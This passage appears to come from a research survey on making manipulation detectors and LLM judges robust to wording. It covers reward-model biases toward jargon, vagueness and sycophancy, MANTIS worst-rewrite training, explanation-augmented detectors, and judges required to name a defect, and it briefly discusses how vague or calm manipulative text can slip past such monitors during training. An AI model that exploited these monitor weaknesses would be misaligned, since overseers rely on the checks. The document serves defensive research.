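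The bias probably came in part from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork comparisons, raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer had any. This preference is weak, yet jargon produced some of the worst miscalibration. Across all five features, having more of the feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. As with hedges, a small imbalance in the labels may be enough to create a strong shortcut, so a manipulation dataset whose wording looks only slightly unbalanced could still bias a classifier.

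To reduce the bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models to prefer the chosen answer to this altered one, and mixed in ordinary comparisons to keep the data varied. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench barely changed.

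The averages combine very different results. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The researchers call these increases overcorrection. Before retraining, the models had favoured lists about as often as people did, and sycophancy less often than people did.

The added pairs make overcorrection likely because each one sets a good answer without the feature against a worse answer with it, and none includes a good answer that has the feature. A model trained on them learns to penalize the feature rather than ignore it. A developer who corrected a manipulation classifier by adding only honest, forceful warnings could instead teach it that forceful texts are honest, which would make it more likely to miss faked alarms. Rewriting both honest and manipulative texts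 in both forceful and plain styles avoids this.

The improvement on vagueness may be the most useful for a model trained with a manipulation penalty. If the classifier rarely flags vague text and the reward model prefers it, both steer the trained model toward vague text. This retraining removes much of the reward model's preference.

### Training on the hardest rewrite

A fixed set of style pairs may miss the rewording that troubles a classifier most. *MANTIS* uses six rewrites of each news article and lets the detector's own mistakes decide which one to train on. Two rewrites change the writing style (mainstream or tabloid), two change the emotion (neutral or stronger), and two change whether the article aims to inform the public or to attract engagement. At each training step, the method finds the rewrite on which the detector does worst and minimises

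λ × loss on the original + (1 − λ) × loss on the worst rewrite,

where the loss is −ln of the probability that the detector gives to the correct label, and λ was about 0.7.

Suppose a manipulation classifier assigns a 63% probability of manipulation to an honest but forceful alarm and 10% to an honest, calm memo. The losses are −ln 0.37 ≈ 0.99 and −ln 0.90 ≈ 0.11, so training concentrates on the alarm. For a manipulative message, the calm version has the larger loss, so training concentrates on that version instead. The method therefore works against both false positives on forceful text and missed manipulation in calm text.

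*MANTIS* mainly measures the share of correctly classified articles that a detector gets wrong after at least one of three test rewrites. For its detector, the share was 5.1% on the celebrity news in GossipCop, compared with 8.6% for SheepDog, the earlier detector trained on altered styles. Training on a random rewrite instead of the worst one gave 9.0%, so the choice of rewrite accounts for most of the benefit. On PolitiFact, the share was 7.5%, compared with 8.6% for a detector that Tahmasebi and colleagues had trained to resist changes of sentiment, but with 90 test articles that difference is about one article. Accuracy on unaltered news did not fall on either collection.

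In the same test, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a larger model prompted without fine-tuning, changed at least one correct verdict on 24.7% of the PolitiFact articles it had classified correctly. This is some evidence that larger models are also sensitive to presentation.

The method's rewriting prompts hold certainty fixed, so the training does not reduce a manipulation classifier's reliance on certainty markers. To address this, a developer would have to add rewrites with and without phrases like "there is no doubt" and check each rewrite against the evidence.

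The second, more serious weakness is that choosing the worst rewrite also favours rewrites whose labels have become wrong. Human checkers found that 58 of 60 rewrites preserved the facts. If errors occur independently at that rate, about 18% of articles have at least one faulty rewrite among their six. In manipulation detection, even a rewrite that preserves the facts can change the correct label, and the method would then penalise the classifier for flagging correctly.

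A text-only classifier trained this way might catch more calm manipulation. Even with perfect rewrites, though, it would misclassify one of the two alarms and have no basis for flagging the faked all-clear.

### Explanations as extra input

A classifier might rely less on wording if it had other information to use. *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News* gave a detector background text along with each article. GPT-4o wrote this background when asked for extra information about the original article, and the detector received the same background with every emotional version of that article.

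The detector combines the two texts through a gate, a set of learned values g between 0 and 1:

combined = g × (features informed by the explanation) + (1 − g) × (features of the article alone).

When the explanation seems irrelevant, the detector can lower g and rely on the article. The table shows how much more accurate this detector was than SheepDog, in percentage points.

| Collection | Unaltered news | Joy | Anger | Sadness | Happiness |
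|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | +1.8 | +1.0 | −0.7 | +1.2 | +3.9 |
| GossipCop | +0.8 | +1.2 | −0.6 | +0.1 | +1.5 |
| LUN | +1.4 | +1.4 | +1.6 | +1.5 | +1.1 |

The gains are small, and on average they are no larger for emotional rewrites than for unaltered news. The explanations seem to have made the detector slightly better in general, with little sign that they made it less sensitive to emotion. Without the gate and a training term that depends on it, accuracy on emotional versions of LUN was 0.6 to 3.5 points below SheepDog's, so irrelevant background can apparently do harm.

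The test favored the method because GPT-4o wrote each explanation from the original article. In practice, a classifier would receive only the forceful version, and an explanation written from that version might repeat its tone. The researchers acknowledge that such explanations may not be available in real use and do not treat them as verified evidence.

In the bridge example, a language model asked for background could explain why cracked pins are dangerous, but not whether this pin is cracked. The explanation would support the real and faked alarms equally, so a classifier that relied on it would miss the faked one. It would also provide no evidence against the faked all-clear. An extract from the inspection log would be far more useful. If the log also recorded whether anyone had inspected the pin, the classifier would have the information needed to label all four messages correctly.

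### Requiring the judge to name a defect

An LLM judge's criteria could require it to name a false claim, a fact the writer left out, or a claim worded out of proportion to the evidence before flagging a message. "Emotional language" alone would not be a sufficient reason. The judge would also need a record to check claims against, because without one it could write that an honest warning "exaggerates the danger".

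The closest evidence on such a rule comes from mathematics. *ProofPatch* (2026) checks whether statements in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, faithfully express the informal statements they came from. It compares an LLM judge with flags based on evidence from Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs. When the kernel refuted a statement or found it contradictory, 45 of 47 flags were right. With a broader standard of evidence, 75 of 85 flags were right, but they caught only 8.1% of the unfaithful statements, while the judge, which didn't need such evidence, caught 87.2%.

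Evidence helped most on hard material. On graduate-level statements, only 40 of the judge's 78 flags were right, compared with 7 of the 8 flags that rested on evidence. Adding the evidence to the judge's prompt barely changed the judge's accuracy, which went from 0.845 to 0.840.

A manipulation judge that had to prove every defect might similarly raise few false alarms and miss most manipulation. How much it missed would depend on how much the available records cover. False claims about a pin may be easier to refute than an unfaithful mathematical statement, but the use of pressure or guilt would be harder to prove than either.

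Naming a defect is also weaker than proving one, because a judge's stated reason could be wrong, whereas the kernel checks its evidence mechanically. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), which covers the checking of legal citations, found that prompts grounded in the cited page raised recall but also raised the false positive rate by between 1.0 and 24.7 points. The increase was smallest for Claude Opus 4.6 and largest for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A judge can evidently have the right page and still misjudge how it bears on the claim. A person or a program would still have to confirm that the log contradicts the sentence the judge named.

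With a complete log, the judge could cite the cosmetic crack as evidence against the faked alarm and the missing inspection as evidence against the faked all-clear. It would have nothing to cite against the honest messages. Without a log, it should pass all four messages, including the two manipulative ones. A developer could use the strict rule for the manipulation penalty and an ordinary judge, which would catch more manipulation, to choose which reports a person checks.
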